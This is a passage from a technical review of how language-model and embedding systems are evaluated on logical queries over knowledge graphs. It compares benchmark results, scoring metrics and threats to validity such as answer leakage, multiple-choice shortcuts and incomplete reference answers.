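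### Navigating a graph that no model has seen

*GraphWalk* offers a more controlled comparison because the names in its graphs are random strings of letters, so models cannot answer from memory. The main test uses graphs of up to 100 entities. For each model, a program generates 120 questions by filling in 12 templates for each of ten graphs. The model either gets the whole graph in its prompt or explores the graph with tools.

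The model has four simple tools. One finds entities with a given property value, one lists everything linked to an entity, one lists all the values of a property, and one only records the model's notes. The model can use them for up to 30 rounds but cannot write a query, so it has to do every intersection, negation and count itself.

| Model | Exactly right, tools (%) | Exactly right, prompt (%) | F1, tools | F1, prompt |
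|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 15.0 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.2 | 5.8 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7 | 16.7 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.2 | 17.5 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| o3-mini | – | 22.5 | – | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | – | 49.2 | – | 0.66 |

The results in *GraphWalk* support its conclusion that tools improve accuracy, but not its conclusion that they also improve precision, recall and F1. Across the five models tested both with and without tools, F1 fell for all five when they used tools, precision rose for none, and recall rose for only one, by 0.01.

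Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions because tools made the answers more all-or-nothing. If every exactly right answer has an F1 of 1, GPT-4.1's other answers had an average F1 of about 0.20 with tools and 0.37 with the graph in the prompt. A model that reads the whole graph can often name some of the right entities, while one that explores it with tools may start in the wrong place or run out of rounds and return almost nothing.

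With the tools, the number of exactly right answers across the five models rose from 72 to 130 out of 600. Half of the 58 additional answers came from the simplest template, which asks for entities with a given property value and which a single tool call can answer. Another 18 came from questions about links whose property differs from a given value.

Tools did not help the models combine conditions. On the templates for intersection and for "linked to one type but not to another", the five models got one of 100 questions right with tools and two without. On the two counting templates, they got none right with tools and three without. An intersection question may require the model to look up the links of every entity of one type (about 25 in these graphs) and then compare the results.

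A single Cypher query can do the same work. *GraphWalk* gets its reference answers by running such queries, so an engine given the right query would necessarily score perfectly. The experiment did not include models that write Cypher. Including them would have separated the benefit of lookups from the benefit of leaving the logic to an engine.

Tools can help much more when they do part of the combining, as the same paper's maze test shows. GPT-4.1 solved one of ten mazes when the maze was in the prompt and all ten with tools. One tool finds the shortest route through the cells already visited. The graph also stores each cell's straight-line distance to the goal, which the prompt version leaves out.

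Tools became more useful as the graphs grew. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for different numbers of entities.

| Model | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, tools | 29.2 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt | 17.5 | 29.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| o4-mini, prompt | 49.2 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 4.2 |

GPT-4.1 with tools hardly changed, probably because each lookup returns only a small part of the graph. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 59 correct answers to five, although the largest graph still fitted in its prompt. The larger graphs also had twice as many entity types, relation types, properties and values. This may explain why GPT-4.1 did better from the prompt at 150 entities than at 100, as more types and values can mean shorter answer sets. Neither reasoning model had tools in this experiment, so the results don't show whether tools would have prevented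 o4-mini's decline.

### Filling gaps in the graph from memory

A database engine cannot find an answer that depends on a missing triple. *Logic Query of Thoughts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LGOT, a system that uses a language model to fill such gaps. LGOT splits a query into single links and answers each one twice, once with ChatGPT and once with a link predictor that scores every entity in the graph.

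For example, the query "Which films did the actors in A direct?" may be run on a graph that lacks the triple for Ben's role in A. The link predictor may give Ben a low score, but ChatGPT may name him from its training data. LGOT then raises Ben's score if ChatGPT's confidence in him is high enough relative to its confidence in its top answer. LGOT puts up to ten of the highest-scoring people into the next question to ChatGPT, "Which films did Ada, Ben or Cara direct?" For intersections, unions and negations, a program combines the scores with CQD's product formulas.

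The main test used film questions from the MetaQA collection, with half of the graph's links randomly deleted. The table shows Hits@1 in percent. The third row shows a simpler combination that runs QTO on the whole query and adds ChatGPT's answers at the end of the list.

| System | 1p | 2p | 3p | 2u | pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.1 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 11.2 |
| QTO | 61.4 | 40.9 | 44.9 | 86.4 | 48.1 |
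| QTO, then ChatGPT | 76.5 | 47.5 | 60.2 | – | – |
| LGOT | 77.7 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 52.6 |

Combining the two sources at every step helps mainly on chains. LGOT beats the simpler combination by 11.2 points on 2p queries but by only 1.2 on 1p, where there is no intermediate step to correct. The two methods score the same on intersections from another collection, GraphQuestions. Adding ChatGPT to QTO also raises scores much less on unions and negation (4.0 and 4.5 points) than on chains (16.3 to 23.0 points).

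LGOT's accuracy measures how well the model and the link predictor supply missing facts, while a program ensures that the logic is applied correctly. On the complete graph, QTO alone answers nearly every question. LGOT also depends on real names, and the LGOT paper notes that the method does not work on queries written with ID codes, such as those in the standard benchmarks.

ChatGPT's scores on GraphQuestions cast some doubt on the figures. Its Hits@1 is 18.4% in the comparison with the full graph and 28.8% in the one with half the links deleted. ChatGPT on its own never uses the graph, so deleting links can't explain the gap, and the two comparisons must differ in some other way.

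### Rating single conditions

Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *OrLog*, also give the logic to a program, but their model rates given candidates instead of naming answers. For "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums", a search program first finds 20 candidate entities in Wikipedia. A language model splits the question into four conditions and writes the formula that connects them:

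museum ∧ (Paris ∨ Amsterdam) ∧ ¬art

For each candidate and condition, the model then reads a prompt that ends by asking whether the condition is true or false. It doesn't write an answer. OrLog takes the logits of the tokens "True" and "False" and turns them into a rating between 0 and 1:

rating = exp(logit of True) / (exp(logit of True) + exp(logit of False))

ProbLog, a program for logic with probabilities, combines the ratings. If a candidate scores 0.9 for being a museum, 0.8 for Paris, 0.1 for Amsterdam and 0.3 for art, the result is

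0.9 · [1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.1)] · (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.52

This treats the conditions as independent, although a museum in Paris is normally not in Amsterdam.

The test used 1,727 questions from QUEST, a collection built from Wikipedia categories. With Llama 3.3 70B and the better of two search programs, OrLog's first answer was correct for 30.8% of the questions. When the same model judged the whole question for each candidate, the first answer was correct for 26.3%. Neither method could have exceeded 57%, because the search program found no correct candidate for the other 43% of questions.

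Those scores depend on giving the model a description of each candidate. With only the candidate's name, OrLog fell to 16.1%, below both the model alone (19.2%) and the search program alone (18.2%). It also did worse with a weaker model, because exact logic cannot make up for unreliable ratings. With Mistral 7B and descriptions, OrLog scored 16.0% and the model alone 26.0%.

OrLog's lead with Llama may not come only from better logic. OrLog gives each candidate a graded score, while the competing method answers only true or false and so cannot rank the candidates it accepts. Graded scores would help most in choosing the first answer, and the lead does disappear over the first ten answers (a precision of 13.1% for OrLog and 13.3% for the model alone). A fairer control would compute the same kind of graded score for the whole question.

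However, the differences between operators suggest that OrLog's gains come at least partly from how it handles logic. It gained almost nothing on questions that used only "and", two to three points on those with "not", and most on those with "or". Graded scores alone should have helped with "and" too. Hoveyda and colleagues also found that models judging the whole question tended to read "or" as "and", rejecting candidates that met only one condition. All the conditions in these questions concern the same entity, so the test does not cover chains of relations.

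### Choosing from a shortlist

PathHD, described in *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), leaves even less to the language model. A program assigns each relation a random set of matrices and represents a chain of relations by multiplying their matrices in order. Because the order of multiplication matters, "founded by, then CEO of" gets a different representation from "CEO of, then founded by". The program compares the chains in the graph with a plan for the question and keeps the three most similar. The language model receives these three paths and chooses the answer in a single call.

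| Final step | WebQSP, Hits@1 (%) | CWQ, Hits@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program takes the most similar path | 85.4 | 70.8 |
| Model chooses from three paths | 86.2 | 71.5 |
| Model chooses from all paths | 85.8 | 70.7 |

PathHD's language model adds less than one point to the accuracy the program achieves alone. PathHD's accuracy therefore mostly measures how well the program ranks paths, and a comparison with GPT-4 answering from memory (73.2% and 55.6%) is weak evidence of how well either language model reasons. The published algorithm also does not specify how the question's wording determines the plan, the step that most resembles translation.

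The language model is most useful when a question has two conditions, because the program ranks each path separately. One question asked for a film that Logan Lerman acted in and Mary Jo Markey edited. The program's top path covered only the editor, so on its own it returned wrong films. The language model itself intersected that path with another about actors and correctly answered *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*.

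## How answers are selected and scored

The systems described so far return their answers in three formats. An embedding-based system ranks every entity in the graph. A language model usually writes a list of any length, but in a multiple-choice test it picks from a few given options. Most metrics suit only one of these formats, so two systems with the same knowledge can get very different scores.

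### One list, several scores

Suppose the reference answers to a query are a, b and c, and a language model lists a, b and x.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The two sets differ | 0 |
| F1 | 2 · 2 / (3 + 3) | 0.67 |
| Precision@10 | 2 / 10 | 0.2 |
| Hits@1, judged by the first item | a is correct | 1 |
| Hits@1, averaged over the correct answers | a and b have rank 1, c has no rank | 0.67 |

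The two versions of Hits@1 differ because the ranking benchmarks score every correct answer, not only the top item. Changing the order of the list to x, a, b leaves F1 at 0.67 but lowers both versions of Hits@1 to 0. A prompt that asks only which entities meet the conditions does not instruct the model to put its most confident answer first.

### Why an omitted answer has no rank

Ranking benchmarks use filtered ranks, so correct answers do not lower one another's rank. For multi-step queries, the usual procedure also excludes easy answers from the ranking, as *Transformers for Complex Query Answering over Knowledge Hypergraphs* (2025) describes.

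If an embedding-based system ranks a, b, x, c and then everything else, the filtered ranks of the correct answers a, b and c are 1, 1 and 2, and the MRR is (1 + 1 + ½)/3 = 0.83. If the language model lists only a, b and x, the filtered rank of c could be anything from 2 to 14,503, because FB15k-237 has 14,505 entities. Counting c's reciprocal rank as zero gives an MRR of 0.67, and placing c at random among the remaining entities gives almost the same value. Leaving c out of the average gives an MRR of 1, but a model that named only a would then also score 1.

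The ROG papers compare a written list with rankings. Zhang and colleagues have the model return one entity ID per line and use mean reciprocal rank (MRR) as the main score. The MRR formula in the first of the two papers, *A Large Language Model Based Method for Complex Logical Reasoning*, uses the rank of "the correct answer" in the candidate list. It doesn't define a score for an answer missing from the list, and it assumes that each query has one correct answer.

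*Strikingness-Aware Evaluation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on dated events. These models output 100 candidates without scores, so the paper reports only Hits@k for them and treats MRR as not applicable. Hits@10 is still usable because 100 candidates are normally enough to show whether an answer is among the first ten.

Another solution is to turn the ranking into a list by choosing a cutoff. If the embedding-based system returns only its top three entities, it gets the same F1 of 0.67 as the language model. It is better to choose the cutoff on validation queries, because choosing it on the test queries would favour the ranking system.

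### LARK's Hits@k table

LARK's prompts ask which entities have a certain link, not which are most likely, yet Choudhary and Reddy report MRR and Hits@k for its answers. These are some of the scores for the decomposed prompts:

| Graph | Query type | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@3 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL995 | 1p | 83.2 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| FB15k-237 | 1p | 70.0 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
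| FB15k | 2i | 67.8 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| FB15k | 2u | 51.9 | 22.8 | 92.7 | 84.7 |
| FB15k | pi | 54.5 | 24.3 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

Under the standard definition, Hits@k can't fall as k grows, but the reported scores do fall for five of the 27 combinations of graph and negation-free query type, the 2u score among them. MRR also can't be lower than Hits@1, because an answer at rank 1 adds 1 to both and a lower-ranked answer adds only to MRR. The reported MRR is lower for four of the 27 combinations, including 1p on all three graphs.

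A different definition could explain some of this, but not the results for pi queries. Choudhary and Reddy describe the score as "the accuracy of predicting correct candidates in the top-K results", which could mean the share of the first k listed entities that are correct. That share can fall as k increases. If the first two entities are correct and the third is wrong, it drops from 100% to 67%. For pi queries, the first entity is right 24.3% of the time, so the share over three entities can be at most (24.3 + 100 + 100)/3 = 74.8%, but the table has 91.2%.

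Hits@3 and Hits@10 are also identical in 22 of the 27 combinations. Short lists would produce this pattern, because a correct answer is then either near the top or absent.

The paper states that the code for all its experiments is public, but the code may not settle the question. Ecosyste.ms' record of the repository, *Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2023), shows that as of October 2024 the last change was on 2 May 2023. Meta released Llama 2, the model behind the published scores, that July. The scoring code may have stayed the same, but readers can't assume that the public version produced this table.

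The high 1p scores raise a separate doubt about which answers LARK's evaluation counts. A 1p prompt contains only triples with the query's entity and relation, and the IDs reveal nothing about the entities. If the evaluation had counted only hard answers, whose triples are missing, the model would have had to guess among thousands of IDs. An MRR of 83.2 is plausible only if most of the scored answers were in the prompt. BetaE's 53.0 in the same comparison measures how well it predicts missing links, so the 30-point gap is between a score for looking facts up and a score for predicting them.

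LARK's scores are more useful for comparing its own variants, which presumably share scoring code, than for comparing it with ranking systems. A fair comparison would score the answer sets LARK returned, using F1 and the same reference answers for every system.

### Hits@1 without a ranking

Other systems have the same problem as LARK. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of several systems with their code. These systems retrieve facts from a graph and have a language model answer from them. Three of them, RoG (unrelated to ROG), GNN-RAG and G-Retriever, report Hits@1 as their main score, but their code does not rank answers. RoG and GNN-RAG count a response as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. By that rule, "Ben acted in it, but Ada did not" counts as correct when the reference answer is Ada.

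Papers also define "accuracy" differently. Some require an exact match, while others accept a matching piece of text. Many papers copy their competitors' scores from earlier publications, which carries the inconsistency into new comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues propose calling the lenient score Hits@Any, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in the returned set. They pair it with Hits@Hard, the share for which the set includes one particular answer whose direct triple they removed from the graph. A set that includes another correct answer but not that one scores 1 on Hits@Any and 0 on Hits@Hard.

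The test questions ask about single relations, such as who somebody's brother is. The triple that states one answer, the "hard" answer, is removed, but others that imply it remain, such as two triples about the family's parents. Hits@Any gives full marks for any correct answer, so a system could still succeed by naming another brother. For all six systems on all three graphs, a smaller share of Hits@Any successes included the hard answer once its direct triple was removed.

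### Choosing among options

Multiple choice avoids the problem of ranks, but it makes the score depend on which wrong options are offered. The model also doesn't have to recall a name, which helped with reverse questions in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

Take the question "Who acted in A and directed B?" and add two people to the film graph, Dan, who directed B but did not act in A, and Eve, who has no link to either film. The options are:

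| Option | Acted in A | Directed B |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | yes | yes |
| Cara | yes | no |
| Dan | no | yes |
| Eve | no | no |

A model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. A model that checks only who acted in A must guess between Ben and Cara, so it scores 50% without performing an intersection. Checking only who directed B leaves Ben and Dan, which also gives 50%.

If a model checks only one condition and n wrong options meet it, the model's expected score is 1/(1 + n). A model that checks only the acting credits would score 100% if all three wrong options were like Eve, but would be at chance if all three were like Cara. In the second case, a model that checks only the directing credits would score 100%. With four options, at least one of these shortcuts always gives an expected score of 50% or more. A fifth option allows two wrong answers of each kind, which lowers the expected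 score of both shortcuts to 33%.

COM2 is a large multiple-choice set built from graph queries. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*, drew the queries from a graph of everyday events and their causes and effects. An intersection might ask for a common effect of two events. They sampled four wrong options per query, two at random from the whole graph and two from the neighbours of the events in the question. The final questions have the graph's answer, three wrong options and "None of the answers are correct", so chance is 20%. These are some of the results on the 1,317 test questions, in percent:

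| Model | 2i | 3i | 2p | ip | pi | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 33.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 44.7 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4, eight examples with steps | 57.8 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 58.3 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 56.6 | 79.0 | 61.0 |
| DeBERTa, trained on COM2 | 61.2 | 69.9 | 68.6 | 56.6 | 85.2 | 63.8 |

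("All" also includes a type that Fang and colleagues call negation, in which one relation is "hindered by". This is not logical negation, because it requires a link to exist.)

All five models do better with three conditions than with two. The test is multiple-choice, so each extra condition is another clue for ruling out wrong options. If the models had to build and intersect the sets, an extra condition would normally make the task harder.

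The neighbours are harder to rule out than random events, but unlike Cara and Dan, they can fail both conditions. This happens when an event is linked through a different relation from the one in the question, for instance as a cause when the question asks for an effect. A model could then reject it after checking just one condition. GPT-4's score of 57.4% is well above chance, but it is not evidence that the model checked both conditions in 57.4% of cases.

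DeBERTa, with only 435 million parameters, outperformed GPT-4 after training on about 782,000 questions generated from the same graph. It may have learned to combine events or to recognize what this graph's answers tend to look like.

Fang and colleagues had three people answer each test question. The annotators judged the graph's answer correct only 52.1% of the time and found 23.5% of the supposedly wrong options plausible. If the answer key had come from the graph, a model that agreed with the annotators on every question would have scored only about 52%.

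### Matching names

With written lists, a program also has to decide whether "J.K. Rowling" and "J. K. Rowling" are the same entity. *CLR-Fact* uses the Jaro-Winkler similarity, which runs from 0 to 1:

Jaro = ⅓ · (m/|s₁| + m/|s₂| + (m − t)/m)

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + l · p · (1 − Jaro)

Here |s₁| and |s₂| are the lengths of the two names, m is the number of matching characters, t counts matching characters in a different order, and l is the length of the shared beginning. In the usual version, l is at most 4 and p is 0.1.

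The gene names BRCA1 and BRCA2 share four of their five characters. Their Jaro similarity is (0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.867, and an adjustment for their shared beginning raises it to 0.92. With the same adjustment, "Spider-Man 2" and "Spider-Man 3" score 0.97, while "USA" and "United States" score only 0.52, although they name the same country.

*CLR-Fact* compared several thresholds with human checking on a sample of GPT-3.5's answers. The scores are precision@10, in percent:

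| Graph | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.95 | 0.975 | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 27.08 | 23.92 | 21.51 | 19.72 | – | 23.64 |
| PrimeKG | – | 19.97 | 14.25 | 11.81 | 11.20 | 11.40 |

On FB15k-237, raising the threshold from 0.875 to 0.95 lowers the score of the same answers by 7.36 points, more than the 5.78-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the main results. *CLR-Fact* uses 0.90 for FB15k-237 and 0.97 for PrimeKG, where many different genes and proteins have similar codes. The stricter threshold for PrimeKG is well supported, since 0.90 would have given a score far above the human score.

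The program's scores closely match the human scores partly because opposite errors can cancel out in the total. At 0.90, for example, the program accepts the wrong Spider-Man film but rejects "USA". The comparison with human checking covered only GPT-3.5, and the errors may not cancel out for other models. A model that uses abbreviations more often would lose points that GPT-3.5 did not.

### Correct answers that the graph lacks

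Even with perfect name matching, a correct answer can be scored as wrong if the reference set is incomplete. If x in the list a, b, x is a correct answer missing from the graph, the true reference set is {a, b, c, x}, and the model's F1 should be 2 · 3/(3 + 4) = 0.86 instead of 0.67.

Missing reference answers can also lower ranking scores. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022), Yang, Lin and Zhang tested BetaE on which sports the 1956 Summer Olympics included. The two reference answers, swimming and sailing, both had a filtered rank of 5, for an MRR of 20%. The four entities ranked above them were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, which were also part of those Games. When the researchers added these and two more missing sports to the reference set, the MRR rose to 82%, although the ranking had not changed.

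They also derive how MRR responds to a better model. N is the number of correct answers to a query outside the training data, β is the chance that any one of them is missing from the reference set, and ℓ is the chance that the model recognises it:

MRR ≈ [ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] / [β · (N + 1)]

With N = 43 and β = 0.35, a model that recognises 70% of the correct answers (ℓ = 0.7) gets an MRR of about 19%, and one that recognises all of them gets about 22%. The gain is small because the better model finds more of the reference answers but also ranks more of the correct answers missing from the reference set above them. With the same N and β, and ℓ near 0.7, keeping the risk of ranking two models the wrong way round to 5% takes at least 1,140 queries if they differ by five percentage points in ℓ, and 28,500 if they differ by one.

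The formula assumes that the missing facts are unrelated to what the model predicts, which is doubtful when comparing embedding-based systems with language models. An embedding-based system learns from the graph and may reproduce its gaps, while a language model is trained on text about sports, films and people that the graph never covered. Incomplete reference answers therefore probably lower the language model's score more. Freebase, the source of FB15k-237, also stopped taking new facts in 2015, so a recent model can lose points for answers based on later facts.

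*CLR-Fact* gives missing answers as its reason for using precision@10 instead of Hits@k. But precision@10 also counts a correct answer as wrong if it is missing from the answer set, so it does not solve this problem.

### Grading by another model

A language model can recognise that "USA" and "United States" refer to the same country, and Madhwal and colleagues used one to judge whether answers had the same meaning as the reference. Evaluators could also use one to judge whether an answer missing from the graph is true, but this is much riskier because the grading model may make the same factual errors as the tested model.

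COM2 tests a model that also helped to build its questions. Fang and colleagues used this model, Vera, to discard implausible triples, about 10% of the graph, and to choose which neighbours of an event the queries could use. Vera scored 46.1% when tested. The human answer key limits any advantage Vera gained from helping to select the questions.

Even small grading errors can make systems look more alike than they are. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, a system whose true precision is 24% will appear to have

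0.24 · 0.95 + 0.76 · 0.05 = 26.6%

while one at 90% will appear to have 86%. Human checks on a sample of each system's answers can estimate the two error rates, and the calculation can then be reversed: (0.266 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.24.

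## What an accuracy gap between systems can show about reasoning

Even with correct scoring, one system can beat another because it had more facts, an easier task or earlier access to the test data. An accurate benchmark score can therefore be a poor measure of reasoning. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

### What two systems must share

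A symbolic engine scores perfectly on queries over its own graph, because the reference answers come from executing the same queries on that graph. If benchmark builders hide some triples and count only the hard answers, which can't be found without the hidden triples, the same engine scores zero. It applies intersection and negation equally well in both tests, so the difference in score reflects only which facts it had.

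An accuracy gap between two systems is evidence of better reasoning only if both have the same facts, task, answer format and exposure to the test data. The lower-scoring system should also be a strong one of its kind.

Changing the task can change which system scores higher. In *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query* (2024), systems classify proposed answers as right or wrong instead of ranking all entities, and easy answers also count. On the smaller queries over FB15k-237, GNN-QE scores higher than QTO in all six reported results, by 0.5 to 13.5 points. In the usual ranking test on the same graph, QTO has the higher MRR on 13 of the 14 query types. The queries also differ between the two tests, so the answer format may not be the only cause of the reversal. For large queries, the paper also includes an ordinary SQL database engine, which is a fair comparison when easy answers count.

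The same change can look like an improvement or a decline depending on the answer format. Gu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their four-step questions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy from 55.4% to 73.1% but lowered its exact-match score on open questions from 20.7% to 14.8%. They attribute the drop to long responses, averaging 1,812 tokens, in which the scoring program often failed to find the final answer.

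A weak version of a competing method can also create a gap. CQD combines the scores of single links, but its link predictor never learned to put the scores of different relations on a common scale. Suppose its scores for "acted in" run from 0.1 to 0.2 and its scores for "directed" from 0.6 to 0.9. If CQD uses the minimum as its "and", the acting score always decides the result and the directing condition has no effect. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering*, corrected this by training a small function that adjusts each score s:

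new score = (1 + α) · s + β

The addition makes the model 0.03% larger and lets it handle negation, which the original CQD could not. The extended model's average MRR over three graphs was 35.1, compared with 34.4 for the best earlier system. Part of a language model's lead over the original CQD may therefore come from CQD's badly matched scales.

### What LARK had in its prompts

LARK's comparison with embedding-based systems probably breaks the first two conditions, the same facts and the same task.

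The competing systems had to predict hidden links. *Conditional Logical Message Passing Transformer for Complex Query Answering* (2024) scores only hard answers, which depend on such links, and its 27 BetaE scores on queries without negation match those in Choudhary and Reddy's LARK paper, except that the ip and pi columns are swapped. Its column order matches that of Xia and colleagues, so the LARK paper almost certainly mislabels the two columns. With the labels corrected, LARK scores higher than BetaE on ip queries over all three graphs, whereas the printed table shows it behind on two.

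LARK's high 1p scores suggest that the answers were in its prompts, and the prompt lengths support this. On all three graphs, the shortest 1p prompt has 58 tokens and the median prompt has 61. A triple needs at least five tokens (three IDs and two commas), so the three-token difference is too small to fit another one, and at least half of the prompts contain no more triples than the shortest. If those prompts contained no triples, half of the queries would have added almost nothing to the average, and the MRR could not have exceeded about 50%. LARK's 1p scores are higher than that, at 73.6 on FB15k, 70.0 on FB15k-237 and 83.2 on NELL995.

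So most of these prompts must have contained at least one triple, and probably just one. The entity at the other end of such a triple is an answer, and LARK must have got credit for naming it. Either the evaluation counted easy answers, or the program retrieved triples from a graph that included the hidden triples.

This is an inference from published figures, but other evidence fits it:

- FB15k-237 leaves out the near-duplicate relations that make FB15k's hidden links easy to predict. GNN-QE's 1p score is 88.5 on FB15k and 42.8 on FB15k-237, while LARK's falls only from 73.6 to 70.0.
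- Restoring the entities' names hardly changed LARK's scores. Names should help a great deal if a model has to guess a missing fact about a film or a country, but they are unnecessary for copying an answer from a triple.
- Choudhary and Reddy write that the program can identify the neighbourhoods "containing the answers".
- When Xia and colleagues measured how the share of necessary triples in the prompt affects LACT, which has a similar design, they assumed that simple queries had all of them.

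A scoring error could also have raised the figures, since some of LARK's published Hits@k scores are impossible. The paper's retrieval formula is inconclusive because, as printed, it requires both ends of a triple to be entities named in the query, which would leave almost every 1p prompt empty. The public code is also inconclusive, because the last change that Ecosyste.ms lists came before the release of Llama 2. No published critique seems to raise this point, and Choudhary and Reddy do not appear to have responded to it publicly.

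If LARK was looking up answers, it should be compared with a program that runs the same query over the same triples. For 1p queries on FB15k-237, 99.9% of the prompts held every triple that LARK's retrieval would collect, so such a program would score close to 100. LARK's MRR of 70.0 is therefore poor for reading a triple, though it would be remarkable for predicting missing links.

### The competitors that LARK left out

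Choudhary and Reddy report that LARK beats earlier systems by 140% on queries with negation. This is the average percentage gain over BetaE on NELL995, where LARK's lead is largest. The same calculation gives 94% on FB15k and 116% on FB15k-237. BetaE was also one of the weakest systems available for negation. The table shows the average MRR over the five negation types, with LARK's scores taken from its own paper:

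| System | FB15k | FB15k-237 | NELL995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaE | 11.8 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| ConE | 14.8 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| LMPNN | 20.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| GNN-QE | 38.6 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| QTO | 49.2 | 15.5 | 12.9 |
| LARK | 19.4 | 11.1 | 12.7 |

QTO has the highest average on every graph, but leads by only 0.2 points on NELL995. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) reports that GNN-QE's negation scores are 95.1% higher than ConE's, averaged over the three graphs. The scores for GNN-QE and QTO come from the comparison by Xia and colleagues, which contains some errors, but *Complex Logical Query Answering by Calibrating Knowledge Graph Completion Models* (2024) gives the same scores for GNN-QE.

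On FB15k, GNN-QE and QTO both score higher than LARK on all 14 query types. That graph's leak favours trained systems, so the result doesn't show that they reason better than LARK, but it does show that LARK's lead depends on the choice of graph and competitors. On FB15k-237, LARK has the higher average on queries without negation (41.1 against 33.5 for QTO), but the difference between looking up answers and predicting them matters most in this comparison.

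The same question applies to LACT, whose 1p score on FB15k-237 is 76.5, compared with 49.0 for QTO. A fair test of either system would remove the hidden triples from the graph before retrieval and count only hard answers. A language model would probably do very badly on such a test if IDs replaced the names, so the test would need the original names. But the model may have memorized the missing facts, and the test would have to account for that.

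### Other explanations for a right answer

Even when two systems have the same facts and task, a right answer can come from something other than applying the query's logic. Each of the usual alternatives calls for a different control:

| Alternative explanation | Control | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the answer | Invented names or random graphs | A random graph has no patterns from which to predict missing facts |
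| The model checks only part of the query | Wrong candidates that fail just one condition, or a separate score for each step | A model can guess a single step too |
| The prompt contains little besides the answer | The same triples for every system, including irrelevant ones | Long prompts also test how well a model searches text |
| The wording happens to suit the model | Reworded and repeated questions | A new wording can change the difficulty |

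The effect of controlling for memory depends on the task. Using invented names hardly changed scores on KG-LLM-Bench, where the triples were in the prompt, but reduced closed-book scores almost to zero in *SynthWorlds*. The random graphs in *GraphWalk* also rule out answers from memory, but they cannot be used to test how well a system predicts missing links.

### Comparing a whole query with its steps

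One way to control for missing knowledge is to measure a system's accuracy on single steps, then check whether its accuracy on the whole query is lower than the single-step results would predict.

*Learning Representations for Reasoning* plots each embedding-based system's score on complex queries against its score on 1p queries. On FB15k-237, CQD scores higher than GNN-QE on 1p queries (46.7 against 42.8) but lower on 2i queries (31.2 against 38.3), so GNN-QE's lead on 2i can't come from better prediction of single links in general. But most of these 2i queries require predicting only one missing link, so the lead may come from making better use of stored triples.

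For language models, the calculation is simple. Suppose a model gets 90% of single-step questions right. If its errors are independent, it should get

0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.729

or 73% of three-step questions right. A much lower score would mean that it often fails to combine steps that it can do separately.

The errors may not be independent. If they all fall on the same 10% of questions, the model should score 90%. If no two fall on the same question, they spoil 30% of the questions and the model should score 70%. A score of 60% is therefore too low for single-step errors alone to explain, however they are distributed. A score of 80% could mean that the model combines steps perfectly and its errors partly overlap, or that its errors overlap almost completely and it also fails to combine some steps.

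The results from *Omanic*, Gu and colleagues' set of four-step questions, show why averages are not enough. The table compares the product of each model's four single-step accuracies with its accuracy on the whole question. When tested on a single step, each model received the correct answers to earlier steps.

| Model | Written reasoning | Predicted from the steps (%) | Whole question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
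| GPT-5.4 | no | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | yes | 65.4 | 72.6 |

At least some models have trouble combining steps, even though every model does at least as well as predicted. Accuracy without written reasoning was only about 60% even on questions where all four separate steps were right. Comparing overall accuracy with the prediction can miss this problem, because a model that fails a step can still pick the right final answer from the four options.

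Guessing also affects that 60%, since some of the correct steps were lucky. If a model knows the answer with probability k and otherwise picks one of four options at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For GPT-5.4 without written reasoning, the accuracies of 85.6%, 87.0%, 84.8% and 66.1% become 81%, 83%, 80% and 55%. If the steps are independent, it knows all four answers for 29% of the questions but gets all four right for 42%. So it really knows the steps in about 70% of the questions on which it gets all four right. If it combined those perfectly and guessed on the rest, it would score

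0.70 + 0.30 · 0.25 ≈ 0.77

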